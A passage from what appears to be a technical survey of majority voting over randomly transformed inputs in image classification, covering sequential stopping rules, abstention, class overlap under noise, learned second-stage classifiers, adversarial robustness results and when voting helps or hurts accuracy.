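On an easy input, the first 20 copies may all produce the same class, and drawing 10,000 would waste computation. But stopping as soon as one class leads would reduce the vote to a single run, because one class always leads after the first copy.

Requiring a larger lead helps only if the margin is known. Suppose two classes have vote probabilities $p$ and $q$, with $p > q$ and $p + q = 1$, and the system stops when either leads by $L$ votes. The wrong class gets there first with probability

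$$\frac{1}{1 + (p/q)^L}.$$

If the true split between two classes is 55 to 45, stopping once one class leads by 35 votes keeps the chance of picking the wrong class below 0.001. This takes about 350 copies on average, compared with about 950 for a vote of fixed size. If the true split is 51 to 49, stopping at the same lead picks the wrong class 20% of the time.

Running PREDICT after every copy until it returns a class is no safer. If the two leading classes are almost equally likely, one of them will eventually pass the threshold by chance, and it will often be the wrong one. Drawing more copies after an abstention and testing again at the same significance level causes the same problem. Voráček points out that the first test has already used up the allowed probability of failure.

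One valid solution is to divide $\alpha$ among the looks. The chance that at least one test fails is at most the sum of their individual failure chances, so four looks at level $\alpha/4$ have a combined failure chance of at most $\alpha$. Voráček describes a scheme of this kind from *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021), with looks at 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 copies. To avoid fixing the number of looks in advance, Voráček tests only when the number of copies is a power of two, and allots $\alpha/(k(k+1))$ to the look at $2^k$ copies. These amounts never add up to more than $\alpha$, however many looks there are.

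Jain, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *PAC Mode Estimation using PPR Martingale Confidence Sequences*, give a rule that allows a look after every copy. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the two highest counts so far and $N = s_1 + s_2$. The system stops and returns the leader when

$$\frac{N+1}{2^N}\binom{N}{s_1} \leq \frac{\delta}{K-1}.$$

The rule works like a bet that two classes are not equally likely. A gambler starts with one unit of money and, before each new vote for either class, splits all their money between the two at even odds, betting more on the class with more votes so far. If the classes are equally likely, no way of splitting the money makes a profit on average, and the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches $1/\varepsilon$ is at most $\varepsilon$. The left side of the rule is 1 divided by that wealth. Because the bound holds over the whole sequence of votes, the system can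 check the rule after every vote. Dividing $\delta$ by $K-1$ accounts for all the classes that the modal class might lose to.

With ten classes and a failure chance of 0.001, the rule stops after 18 unanimous votes, or after about 30 copies if nine votes in ten go to the leader. Checking after every copy requires more votes when the input is close. After 100 copies divided between two classes, the leader needs 74 votes, compared with 67 if the number of copies was fixed in advance. A steady 55 to 45 split takes about 2,560 copies to settle, while PREDICT would return the leader at about 1,100 if someone had chosen that number in advance. Jain and colleagues prove that as the allowed failure chance shrinks, the average number of copies approaches the smallest that any valid rule could achieve. If two classes are exactly tied, the rule may never stop, so a working system needs to abstain after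 a maximum number of copies, which adds no risk of returning a wrong class.

Voráček measured the savings on small photographs, for the related task of deciding whether a class's vote probability exceeds a required value. At the easiest of three settings, a betting method needed 531 copies on average, compared with 1,976 for the four-look scheme. At the hardest, it needed 2,130, compared with 4,623 for the four-look scheme.

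A small pilot vote can also set the number of copies for each input, as in *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021). That algorithm includes the pilot copies in the final count, which is not strictly valid for a test that assumes the number of copies was fixed in advance. Testing only the copies drawn after the pilot avoids the problem.

### What abstaining achieves

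Cohen and colleagues ran PREDICT on ImageNet photographs with noise of strength 0.25 and a level of 0.001. The last column of the table follows from the others.

| Copies | Correct class returned | Wrong class returned | Abstained | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% | 70% |

(One sentence in the paper's appendix gives 4% abstentions for 10,000 copies, but its table and main text both have 1%.)

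A hundred copies took 0.15 seconds per image and 10,000 took 15 seconds. Most of the 15 seconds could be avoided by testing the vote after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 copies and stopping as soon as a test passes. These abstention rates imply that this would take an average of about 570 copies per image. The true average would be somewhat higher, because each test could use only a third of the allowed failure probability.

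Increasing the number of copies from 100 to 10,000 raised the share of images with an answer by 11 percentage points, of which 4 were correct and 7 were wrong. The modal class was often wrong for images with an unsettled vote, so abstaining on them incidentally filtered out errors. However, Cohen and colleagues point out that an adversary can make PREDICT abstain at a high rate by altering an input so that two classes are close to evenly split.

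The test also filters out some wrong answers as a side effect, but only weakly. With 100 copies, 23% of all images passed the test and still got the wrong class. The classifier assigned that wrong class most often to noisy copies of these images, so the test was correct to pass them. When Cohen and colleagues checked the answers against the winner over 100,000 copies, the share that were not the modal class rounded to zero. For example, a six classified as a five on 95 copies out of 100 passes with a p-value of about $10^{-22}$.

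Catching such errors requires a different criterion for abstaining. Däubener, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees*, use a classifier that abstains when its uncertainty is above a threshold, for instance when its highest softmax probability is low. This can catch a mistake that every copy repeats, if the classifier is uncertain about it. It helps less when the classifier is confident, and Däubener and colleagues note that standard networks tend to be overconfident even on inputs they misclassify.

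## When transformed inputs of different classes look alike

A classifier can label an input correctly but assign most of its randomly transformed copies to another class, because the transformation has moved them out of the region that the classifier assigns to the correct class. The majority vote then gives the wrong class.

If the transformation makes inputs of different classes look alike, the model also produces similar outputs for their copies. An input's output distribution is the spread of predicted probabilities over its random copies. Overlap means that inputs with different correct classes have similar output distributions.

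### A class too narrow for the noise

Suppose that each input is a single number, and that a classifier assigns the numbers from −0.5 to 0.5 to class A and all others to class B. The input 0 lies in the middle of A's interval, so the classifier labels it A. Each copy adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and stays inside the interval with probability

$$\Phi(0.5) - \Phi(-0.5) \approx 0.38.$$

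A gets 38% of the votes and B gets 62%, so B is the modal class.

Now suppose that the numbers below −0.5 belong to B and those above 0.5 to a third class, C. The input, the noise and A's interval are unchanged, so A still gets 38%, but B and C get only 31% each, and A wins. A system that merges B and C into a single "not A" class before counting would therefore turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

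The vote can be wrong even when the classifier labels every copy correctly. If numbers above 0.5 belong to another class, that class is the right label for a copy that lands at 0.8. The vote goes wrong because most copies belong to a different class from the input.

Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, worked out how noise changes the set of inputs for which a class wins. With $c$ classes, a class needs at least $1/c$ of the votes to win, and a class that occupies the interval from $-R$ to $R$ gets its largest share at the centre. It therefore cannot win anywhere once

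$$\sigma > \frac{R}{\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2c}\right)},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(u)$ is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $u$. For $R = 0.5$ the limit is about 0.74 with two classes and 1.16 with three.

As the noise increases, A first loses the vote for inputs near the edges of the interval. With two classes and noise of 0.5, A wins for inputs from about −0.47 to 0.47. At 0.7 it wins only from −0.24 to 0.24, and just above 0.74 it doesn't win for any input.

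Images have thousands of dimensions, and small changes to every pixel add up. Noise of strength $\sigma$ in $d$ dimensions moves a copy about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. If a class occupies a ball of radius 1 and one other class surrounds it, the ball vanishes, meaning that the vote no longer returns its class for any input, at a noise strength of 0.651 in three dimensions and 0.141 in fifty. A real network's class regions are not balls, and many are unbounded. Mohapatra and colleagues show that a narrow cone, which is unbounded in one direction, shrinks in proportion to $\sigma$ but never vanishes.

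They found similar effects in a real network trained without noise on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. On unaltered photographs, its accuracy ranged from 78% for the worst class to 96% for the best. With a vote over copies at noise of 0.5, more than three quarters of the classes had zero accuracy, while one class had 98%. We would expect this result if the network assigned the noisy copies of nearly every photograph to the same class.

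Training on noisy images narrowed the accuracy gap between classes, but at noise of 1.0 the vote was still right for 68% of ships and only 22% of cats. Mohapatra and colleagues attribute part of the remaining gap to the training, which enlarges compact classes and can enlarge some too much. Using 10 or 25 noisy versions of each training image at every step, instead of one, helped slightly. Using 50 made things worse, and at noise of 0.5 the accuracy of the worst class fell from 46% to zero.

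### Clean and attacked digits drift together

Kou and colleagues examined the classifier's outputs to find out why such losses occur. They used a small network that reads 98.7% of handwritten test digits correctly, and attacked it with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the network's error. They transformed the images with pixel deflection, which replaces randomly chosen pixels with neighbouring ones. Each digit image has 784 pixels, so 300 deflections replace about a third of them and 800 replace nearly two thirds.

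After deflection, a vote over 100 copies correctly classified 78% of clean eights and 24% of attacked ones. It misclassified the other clean eights as digits such as two and three, as it also did with attacked eights. It labeled some attacked sixes as four or five, like the clean sixes it got wrong.

Kou and colleagues also tracked one image of a six and its attacked version as the number of deflections grew. At first the network's outputs for the two were very different. By 300 deflections their output distributions had similar shapes, and the vote gave the same wrong class for both. The deflections had probably spoiled the attack and left two similarly smudged sixes.

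To measure this drift, they needed to estimate output distributions from 100 copies. Each copy gives ten probabilities, and 100 points are far too few to map out a ten-dimensional distribution. They therefore took one class at a time, placed a narrow bell curve on each of the 100 probabilities for that class, and averaged the curves:

$$h_j(s) = \frac{1}{n\,\delta\sqrt{2\pi}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\!\left(-\frac{(s - p_j(t_i))^2}{2\delta^2}\right).$$

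Here $s$ ranges over probabilities from 0 to 1, and the width $\delta$ is 0.05. Each curve was then divided into bins, like a histogram.

This shortcut ignores how the class probabilities vary together. Suppose the copies of one input give classes A, B and C the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) equally often, and the copies of another give (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) equally often. For both inputs, each class gets 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 equally often, so the class-by-class distributions match. But when A leads, the runner-up is B for the first input and C for the second.

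The distance between two such distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. With $M = (P+Q)/2$ for their average, it is

$$D_{JS}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_s P(s)\log_2\frac{P(s)}{M(s)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_s Q(s)\log_2\frac{Q(s)}{M(s)}.$$

The divergence between $P$ and $Q$ is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no values in common. If a fair coin decides whether to draw a value from $P$ or from $Q$, the divergence is the average number of bits of information that the value gives about the coin flip. Kou and colleagues define the distance between two images as the divergence averaged over the ten classes. They tracked four distances for each digit, where "average" refers to output distributions averaged over many images.

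| Distance | Without deflection | As deflections increase |
|---|---|---|
| From clean images of a digit to their average | Low | Rises |
| From attacked images of a digit to their average | High | Falls |
| From the clean average to the attacked average of the same digit | High | Falls |
| From the clean average of a digit to those of the other nine | High | Falls more slowly |

At 300 deflections, the clean averages of different digits were still further apart than clean images of one digit were from their own average, so the outputs still carried information about the digit, even where the vote was wrong. At 800 deflections, all four distances had converged, which suggests that the differences between digits had been lost. This evidence is inconclusive because the comparison between digits uses averages over many images, which can be close even if individual fives and sixes still differ.

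### Identical outputs and identical averages

If a six and a five have exactly the same output distribution, no rule that uses only the outputs can distinguish them, however many copies are used. Suppose a rule returns "six" for the six with probability $r$. It also returns "six" for the five with probability $r$, because the five produces the same outputs with the same probabilities. The rule is therefore right about the six with probability $r$ and about the five with probability at most $1 - r$, which averages to at most one half. The system does best by returning the digit that more often has this output distribution. If 70% of the images that have it are sixes, the answer "six" is right 70% of the time.

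The classifier's output on the untransformed input is a separate source of information, and here it is correct for both digits. A system can keep it alongside the outputs on the copies, as *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) does. But an attack is designed to corrupt that output, so a defence cannot rely on it.

Voting and averaging can also fail when the output distributions are easy to tell apart. In the example below, the classifier divides all the probability between five and six.

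| | True six | True five |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of six on each copy | 0.95 on 40% of copies, 0.10 on the rest | 0.44 on every copy |
| Mean probability of six | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Share of votes for six | 40% | 0% |
| Mean logit of six minus that of five | −0.14 | −0.24 |

Voting, averaging probabilities and averaging logits all return five for both images, even though the two distributions do not overlap. A rule that returns six whenever at least one copy gives six a probability above 0.9, and five otherwise, would always be right about the five. With ten copies, it would be wrong about the six only 0.6% of the time.

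In an example this simple, one copy would be enough to tell the images apart, because the five always scores 0.44 and the six never does. Real scores vary for both images, so it takes many copies to see the shape of each distribution. It also takes labelled examples to learn which shape goes with which class, because with another classifier or transformation, a split between very high and very low scores could be typical of fives.

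### Learning to read the shapes

Kou and colleagues train a second, much smaller classifier to predict the class from the shapes of the distributions. They make randomly transformed copies of each clean training image, run the original network on them, and estimate the ten class-by-class distributions. They then train the second classifier on these distributions and the image's correct label. In use, the system processes each new input the same way, and the second classifier's answer replaces the vote. The method leaves the original network unchanged and uses no attacked images to train the second classifier.

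They tried a distribution regression network, an ordinary small neural network, and a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. A distribution regression network is a neural network in which each node holds an entire distribution instead of a number. For the handwritten digits in MNIST, one hidden layer of 10 or 20 such nodes was usually enough. For training, 1,000 of the 50,000 MNIST training images were enough, with 100 copies of each. For CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100, they used 10,000 images and 50 copies of each.

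They tested four attacks, and against each one they used pixel noise, pixel deflection, and random resizing with padding. On average the distribution regression network beat voting by 1.7 percentage points on clean digits and 5.9 on attacked ones. On CIFAR-10 they report gains of 6.4 points on clean images and 3.6 on attacked ones. (The detailed results in their appendix average out to 6.6 and 3.7.)

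The gains varied widely. The table gives accuracies in percent for six of the 36 combinations of images, attack and transformation, where "network" means the distribution regression network. Iterated FGSM takes many small steps instead of one, and DeepFool searches for the smallest change that produces an error.

| Images, attack and transformation | Clean: vote | Clean: network | Clean: forest | Attacked: vote | Attacked: network | Attacked: forest |
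|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM, pixel deflection | 87.6 | 96.9 | 97.5 | 17.1 | 22.6 | 32.8 |
| MNIST, iterated FGSM, pixel deflection | 98.9 | 98.8 | 99.3 | 51.3 | 67.3 | 49.1 |
| MNIST, DeepFool, pixel noise | 100 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 93.1 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM, pixel noise | 47.3 | 68.4 | 73.8 | 16.9 | 24.8 | 28.8 |
| CIFAR-100, FGSM, pixel noise | 22.4 | 22.8 | 46.9 | 6.2 | 9.5 | 18.9 |
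| CIFAR-100, FGSM, pixel deflection | 61.7 | 59.5 | 71.8 | 24.5 | 21.8 | 28.9 |

On clean images, the second classifier helps most where the transformation harms the vote most. In the CIFAR-10 row, the vote is wrong for more than half of the clean photographs, and the forest is right for half of those. Where the vote is nearly perfect, the forest has few errors to correct. We would expect this pattern if the transformation often makes the modal class wrong without destroying the information in the outputs.

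The ordinary small network had the worst failures. On digits attacked with DeepFool and transformed with pixel noise, its accuracy was 77.0%, compared with 99.3% for the vote. On CIFAR-100, it was 55.6%, compared with 92.4%. The noise was very weak, at most 10 brightness levels out of 255 for the digits and 3 for the photographs. With so little noise, nearly all copies of a clean image would have given the same confident output, so the training examples probably included few of the less certain distributions of outputs that attacked images produce. With 100 classes, the distribution regression network also did slightly worse than voting in several cases, and the forest was the safer choice.

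On clean digits, adding copies kept improving the accuracy of the second classifier, the distribution regression network, after the accuracy of voting had levelled off. On attacked digits, both accuracies stayed about the same. The network also has no obvious point at which to stop adding copies early, because one class can have a decisive lead in votes while the shape of the distribution is still unclear.

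The claim that the method works without knowledge of the attack also needs qualifying, because Kou and colleagues tuned the strength of each transformation separately for each attack. They chose whatever strength gave the best recovery, regardless of the harm to clean images. On digits, they used 300 deflections against FGSM and 10 against DeepFool. Anyone deploying the method has to choose one strength before knowing which attack they will face.

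### Which images the accuracies include

All the accuracies in that table come from selected images. The original network classified every clean image correctly, so accuracy on those without a transformation would be 100%. The attack succeeded on every attacked image, so accuracy on those without a transformation would be 0%. This is a sensible way to study how a transformation does harm and undoes an attack, but it does not give the accuracy a user would see.

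On clean CIFAR-100 images, with resizing and padding tuned against FGSM, the vote was right for 65.7% of the images that the network had classified correctly and 12.3% of those it had misclassified. The forest, the second classifier, was right for 79.5% and 18.1%. Since the network's own accuracy was 78.9%, these figures imply an overall accuracy on clean images of about 54% for the vote and 67% for the forest. The forest recovers around half of the accuracy lost by voting, but the network is still more accurate on clean images when they are not transformed.

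A replication on CIFAR-10 gave a similar result. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the system with its designers' help and measured 87.5% accuracy on images that the network had first classified correctly. Accuracy on all 10,000 test images was about 83%, compared with 92.8% for the undefended network and about 71% for random resizing and padding without the second classifier.

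For attacked images, the selection leaves out every attack that failed. FGSM succeeded on 53% of the digits and 58% of the CIFAR-10 photographs. The undefended network classified the remaining images correctly, but a defence can misclassify some of them. Kou and colleagues checked such images in one setting on CIFAR-100 and report that accuracy fell from 100% to 65.7% with voting and to 79.5% with the forest. Both figures match those for clean images, so one pair may be a copying error.

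### A test against an attacker who can ask questions

Mahmood and colleagues counted every attacked image, including those on which the attack had failed against the undefended network. Their attacker cannot see inside the defended system but can submit images and read its answers. The attacker trains a substitute network on those images and answers, then alters new images until the substitute misclassifies them. Many of these altered images also fool the defended system.

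The distribution regression network was tested with random resizing and padding on CIFAR-10 and on a set of small greyscale clothing images. The attacker had all the original training images and used twelve methods of altering new ones. The defence changed accuracy by between −4.7 and +2.6 percentage points. Under the method that most harmed the undefended network on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 25.9% without the defence and 24.9% with it.

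The different sets of images explain part of the contrast with the earlier gains. The earlier tests did not count attacked images that the undefended network still classified correctly. Here, under one of the weaker attacks, the undefended network classified 98.6% of the attacked photographs correctly. The defence could therefore correct few errors but introduce many, and accuracy fell to 96.1%. The attacks also differed, because here the attacker learned from the defended system's answers.

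Mahmood and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor result. The system used only resizing and padding, whereas a more successful defence in the same study used up to ten groups of transformations. The system also left the feature-extraction layers unchanged, so an alteration that works against those layers in the undefended network is likely to work against the defended network too.

The comparison was with no defence, so we can't tell whether reading the distributions was better than voting on the same copies. The result does mean that recovering from attacks made for the original network is poor evidence of security.

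### Training on attacked images as well

In *Simple Post-Training Robustness using Test Time Augmentations and Random Forest*, Cohen and Giryes (2024) also put a forest after an unchanged network, but they trained it on both clean images and versions of each image altered by ten different attacks. They make 256 copies of each image with random changes of colour, shape, blur and noise, and give the 1,000-tree forest the raw logits instead of binned distributions.

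They compare this with summing (in effect, averaging) the logits over the same copies. The table gives accuracy in percent over all test images, including those the network misclassified from the start. The last two columns are averages over the ten attacks. SVHN consists of photographed house numbers, and Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Images | Clean: original only | Clean: summed logits | Clean: forest | Attacked: summed logits | Attacked: forest |
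|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9 | 91.7 | 93.8 | 81.7 | 84.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.3 | 70.8 | 71.5 | 53.9 | 56.8 |
| SVHN | 97.4 | 97.1 | 96.9 | 81.3 | 82.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 59.2 | 52.5 | 53.4 | 36.8 | 41.2 |

The forest was one to four points more accurate than summed logits on attacked images and up to two points more accurate on clean ones, though slightly less accurate on clean house numbers. Most of the protection against these attacks therefore came from the copies rather than the forest. The forest performed almost equally well with logits, probabilities or the network's internal features, which suggests that all three carried much the same information about the class on these images. Against an attacker who knew the transformations, the forest's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 5.5%, about the same as for summed logits.

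Because the forest trained on the same ten attacks, these figures probably overstate its performance somewhat, although Cohen and Giryes report that the method also works on attacks left out of training.

### Using agreement and the identity of each copy

More recent methods use parts of the same information without learning the whole shape. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* treats agreement between copies as a sign that a prediction is reliable. In the example with matching averages, this method would flag the true six, whose votes split 40 to 60, and accept the true five, whose copies all agree. It needs no labelled examples, but it can only flag the answer "five" as unreliable, not replace it with "six". It also misses errors that nearly all the copies share.

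Another way to separate such cases is to record which alteration produced each output. *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* (2025) learns a weight for each alteration in a fixed list and uses the weights to average the logits. (Conformal prediction returns a set of classes that contains the correct one with a chosen frequency, and combining the outputs better can make the sets smaller.) If the true six in the example scored 0.95 under mild alterations and 0.10 under strong ones, putting all the weight on the mild ones would give the right answer for both images, since the true five scores 0.44 under either. Learned weights cannot help if the copies are interchangeable draws from one distribution and the system keeps no record of how it made them, because no copy is then more informative on average than any other.

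## When voting raises accuracy and when it lowers it

Engineers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on a test set, a collection of inputs whose correct classes they know. Voting can raise or lower that accuracy, and the average accuracy on individual copies isn't enough to tell which will happen.

### The jury theorem applies to one input at a time

The classic argument for voting is the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. It assumes that a group chooses between two answers by majority and that each member is right with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. Larger groups are then more likely to be right if $p$ is above one half, with a probability that approaches 100% as the group grows, and more likely to be wrong if $p$ is below one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls both conclusions for $p$ above one half controversial, and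 notes rival theorems in which small groups do best or very large ones remain fallible.

Freshly drawn copies of one input are independent of each other, which is hardly true of jurors who hear the same evidence. With two classes, Condorcet's jury theorem therefore holds exactly for each input, where $p$ is the per-copy accuracy on that input. It does not hold for a whole test set if $p$ is the average per-copy accuracy, because $p$ differs from input to input.

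Suppose half the inputs in a two-class test set have a per-copy accuracy of 0.9 and the other half have 0.4. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Copies | Inputs at 0.9 | Inputs at 0.4 | Whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 40.0 | 65.0 |
| 3 | 97.2 | 35.2 | 66.2 |
| 5 | 99.1 | 31.7 | 65.4 |
| 25 | 100.0 | 15.4 | 57.7 |
| 101 | 100.0 | 2.1 | 51.0 |
| Limit | 100 | 0 | 50 |

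The average per-copy accuracy is 65%, which looks favourable, and three copies do beat one. But 101 copies do 14 points worse than one.

Liu gives a formula that explains the turn. Going from $2n+1$ copies to $2n+3$ changes the chance of a right answer on an input with per-copy accuracy $q$ by

$$\binom{2n+1}{n+1}\,[q(1-q)]^{n+1}\,(2q-1).$$

The last factor is positive when $q$ is above one half and negative when it is below, so adding copies moves the accuracy on each input in one direction only. The middle factor shrinks quickly as copies are added when $q$ is far from one half. Increasing the number of copies from one to three raises accuracy by 7.2 points on the inputs at 0.9 and lowers it by 4.8 points on those at 0.4. Increasing it from three to five adds only 1.9 points on the first group and takes away 3.5 on the second. The easy inputs are soon classified correctly almost every time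 and have little left to gain, while accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling.

### Five test sets that all start at 75%

Liu derives every curve of accuracy against number of copies that a two-class vote can produce. Five constructed test sets show the range of these curves. Accuracy with one copy is 75% on each set. The table is calculated from the per-copy accuracies that Liu gives.

| Inputs and their per-copy accuracies | 1 copy | 3 | 5 | 101 | Limit |
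|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 at 1, 1/4 at 0 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| 2/3 at 1, 1/3 at 0.25 | 75.0 | 71.9 | 70.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 7/12 at 1, 5/24 at 0.6, 5/24 at 0.2 | 75.0 | 74.0 | 73.8 | 78.7 | 79.2 |
| 7/10 at 0.9, 3/10 at 0.4 | 75.0 | 78.6 | 78.9 | 70.6 | 70.0 |
| 24/49 at 1, 25/49 at 0.51 | 75.0 | 75.3 | 75.4 | 78.6 | 100.0 |

As the number of copies grows, voting accuracy approaches the share of inputs with a per-copy accuracy above one half, plus half the share at exactly one half. Before that limit, it depends on the imbalance between inputs with per-copy accuracy p and inputs with 1 − p. An input at 0.7 and another at 0.3 cancel because they average 50% with any number of copies. Liu proves that what remains after all such cancelling determines the whole accuracy curve, and that the curve determines what remains. Two quite different test sets can therefore have identical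 curves.

Each input has some probability that a randomly transformed copy of it is classified correctly. If probabilities above one half are always at least as common as those the same distance below it, adding copies never lowers accuracy, and each addition helps less than the one before. Otherwise, accuracy can switch between rising and falling as copies are added, and Liu constructs a case where it switches infinitely often. Even then, the rises and falls add up to at most 50 percentage points.

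Measuring accuracy at a few copy counts is not enough to determine its limit as more copies are added. If every input has a 0.51 chance of being classified correctly on a single copy, a vote over three copies is right 51.5% of the time and the limit is 100%, but if that chance is 0.49, the vote is right 48.5% of the time and the limit is zero. Liu proves that no fixed set of copy counts determines the limit without some assumption about how many inputs have a chance close to one half. Accuracy can also change direction outside constructed examples, as in a 2024 study cited by Liu, where the language model GPT-3.5 answered physics questions by voting over repeated runs and its accuracy rose at first and then fell.

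### Where the wrong votes go

With more than two classes, per-copy accuracy no longer determines the result, even for a single input, because wrong votes can be split among several classes instead of all going to one.

If each copy of an input has a 40% chance of being classified correctly and all the wrong votes go to one class, a vote over three copies is right 35.2% of the time. If each wrong vote is equally likely to go to either of two classes, and ties are broken at random, the vote is right 42.4% of the time. The difference comes entirely from three-way ties, which occur only in the second case, 21.6% of the time, and a random choice gets a third of them right. With five copies, the figures are 31.7% and 44.7%. As more copies are added, accuracy falls towards zero in the first case, because the wrong class gets 60% of the votes on average, and rises towards 100% in the second, because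 each wrong class gets only 30%.

The same change would reverse the outcome of the first example. If the wrong votes on the inputs at 0.4 were split evenly between two classes, the test set's accuracy would tend to 100% instead of 50%. If errors are spread evenly over all the wrong classes, a per-copy accuracy above $1/K$ is enough to make the correct class the most likely vote, where $K$ is the number of classes. With ten classes, that means just over 10%.

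Real errors are rarely spread so evenly. If a transformation makes a palace look like a dome, most of the wrong votes go to "dome". Judging whether voting will help on difficult inputs therefore requires knowing which wrong classes the votes go to, as well as the system's per-copy accuracy.

### How much voting can lose

If the modal class of an input is wrong, at least half of its copies must vote wrongly, because a correct class with more than half of the votes would win. Each such input therefore contributes at least one half to the average error. If $W$ is the per-copy error of an input drawn from the test set, then

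$$\Pr[\text{modal class wrong}] \leq \Pr[W \geq 1/2] \leq 2\,\mathbb{E}[W].$$

With an average per-copy error of 10%, the modal class is wrong for at most 20% of inputs. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023) prove this bound for votes among different classifiers in *When are ensembles really effective?*. The proof also applies to copies, because one classifier applied to a randomly transformed input behaves like a classifier picked at random. Kim, Theisen and colleagues (2024), in *How many classifiers do we need?*, trace the bound to 1998 and note that it is tight but of little practical use. The vote comes close to this worst case when a fifth of the inputs have a per-copy accuracy just under one half, with all their errors on one class, and the rest are always classified correctly.

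The bound is slightly lower for a small fixed set of transformations. The argument in *Selecting a number of voters for a voting ensemble* (2021) gives a factor of $2m/(m+1)$ for an odd number $m$ of voters. Three fixed crops that are each wrong on 10% of inputs can produce a vote that is wrong on 15%, if exactly two of them are wrong whenever any of them is.

*PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) extends the bound to inputs with several acceptable answers. With at most $\ell$ correct classes, the factor is $\ell + 1$, so it rises to three for a photograph of a piano and a trombone where either answer counts. The argument also applies to choosing the class with the highest mean probability. If only one class is correct, this choice is wrong only when the correct class has a mean probability of at most one half, so its error is at most twice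 the average probability that the classifier gives to wrong classes.

Theisen and colleagues also give a condition, called competence, under which the modal class is wrong no more often than an average copy. It requires that, within any given distance of one half, at least as many inputs have a per-copy error below one half as above it. The first example fails this test because the inputs with an error of 0.6 have no counterparts between 0.4 and 0.5. Liu's condition is stricter because it compares inputs at each exact distance, but it guarantees that adding copies never lowers accuracy. Competence held in every case Theisen and colleagues checked, but those were votes among different models, such as separately trained networks and decision trees. Copies that pass through one network share all of its systematic errors, so competence may fail more often for them.

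We can also estimate a limit on how much voting changes accuracy without using any labels. Let $D$ be the chance that two random copies of the same input get different votes, averaged over the inputs. A random copy's vote differs from the modal class no more often than it differs from another random copy's vote, because no class gets more votes than the modal class. The accuracy of the modal class is therefore within $D$ of the average per-copy accuracy. For example, if two copies disagree on 3% of inputs, voting can't change accuracy by more than three percentage points from that of one copy, however many copies are used.

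### The untouched input is the real competitor

All these results compare the accuracy of a vote with the accuracy on a single transformed copy. In practice, the alternative to voting is a single run on the original input, which is often easier to classify than a transformed copy.

Bai, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Can One-Shot Test-Time Data Augmentation Help with Generalization?*, separate the effect of the transformation from the effect of combining. They take two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, and average the vote on the untouched input with the vote on one copy. They measure the loss as a quarter of the squared difference between that average and the correct label. If $a$ is the accuracy on untouched inputs, $a'$ the accuracy on copies and $D'$ the share of inputs on which the two votes differ, their result amounts to

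$$\text{change in loss} = \frac{a - a'}{2} - \frac{D'}{4}.$$

The first term is the loss from using less accurate copies, and the second is the gain from diversity. By this measure, adding the copy helps if the fraction of inputs on which the two votes differ is more than twice the accuracy gap.

The benefit of a second vote depends on how ties are treated. When the two votes differ, their average is zero, which the loss counts as a quarter of an error. A system that has to return a class would pick one of the two at random and be wrong half the time. Suppose the vote from the untouched input is right 90% of the time, the vote from the transformed copy is right 85% of the time, and the two differ on 15% of inputs. Adding the copy's vote lowers the loss from 0.10 to 0.0875 but raises the share of wrong answers from 10% to 12.5%. Diversity can reduce wrong answers only with a third vote, or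 with probabilities that can break the ties.

An experiment by Bai and colleagues shows the same tension between accurate and diverse copies. A network sorted photographs into five new classes after seeing one example of each, averaging the internal features of each image with those of one altered version. Without altered versions, its accuracy was 63.3%. Ordinary edits such as rotations and colour changes lowered it to 57.9%. The paper's method, which distorts the image, adds noise, and has an image generator redraw it with the original as a guide, raised accuracy to 67.1%. With much less noise, the redrawn images were nearly identical to the original, and accuracy was 63.5%. Without the original as a guide, they varied widely but often showed other objects, and accuracy was 53.9%. Using real photographs of the same kind of object, which are both accurate and diverse, gave 78.0%.

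### What transformed copies cost on medical images

Accuracy fell most in the study by Medeiros, where models trained on unaltered medical images had to classify transformed copies. The study tested four models, ranging from a linear classifier with 21,000 parameters to ResNet-18 with 11 million, on collections of images of bowel tissue, skin lesions and blood cells. The table gives accuracy in percent for three of the 12 pairings of model and collection, with probabilities averaged over the copies.

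| Images and network | Untouched | One copy | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel tissue, small network | 88.1 | 51 | 59.6 |
| Bowel tissue, ResNet-18 | 87.0 | 44 | 55.4 |
| Blood cells, ResNet-18 | 95.7 | 75 | 85.7 |

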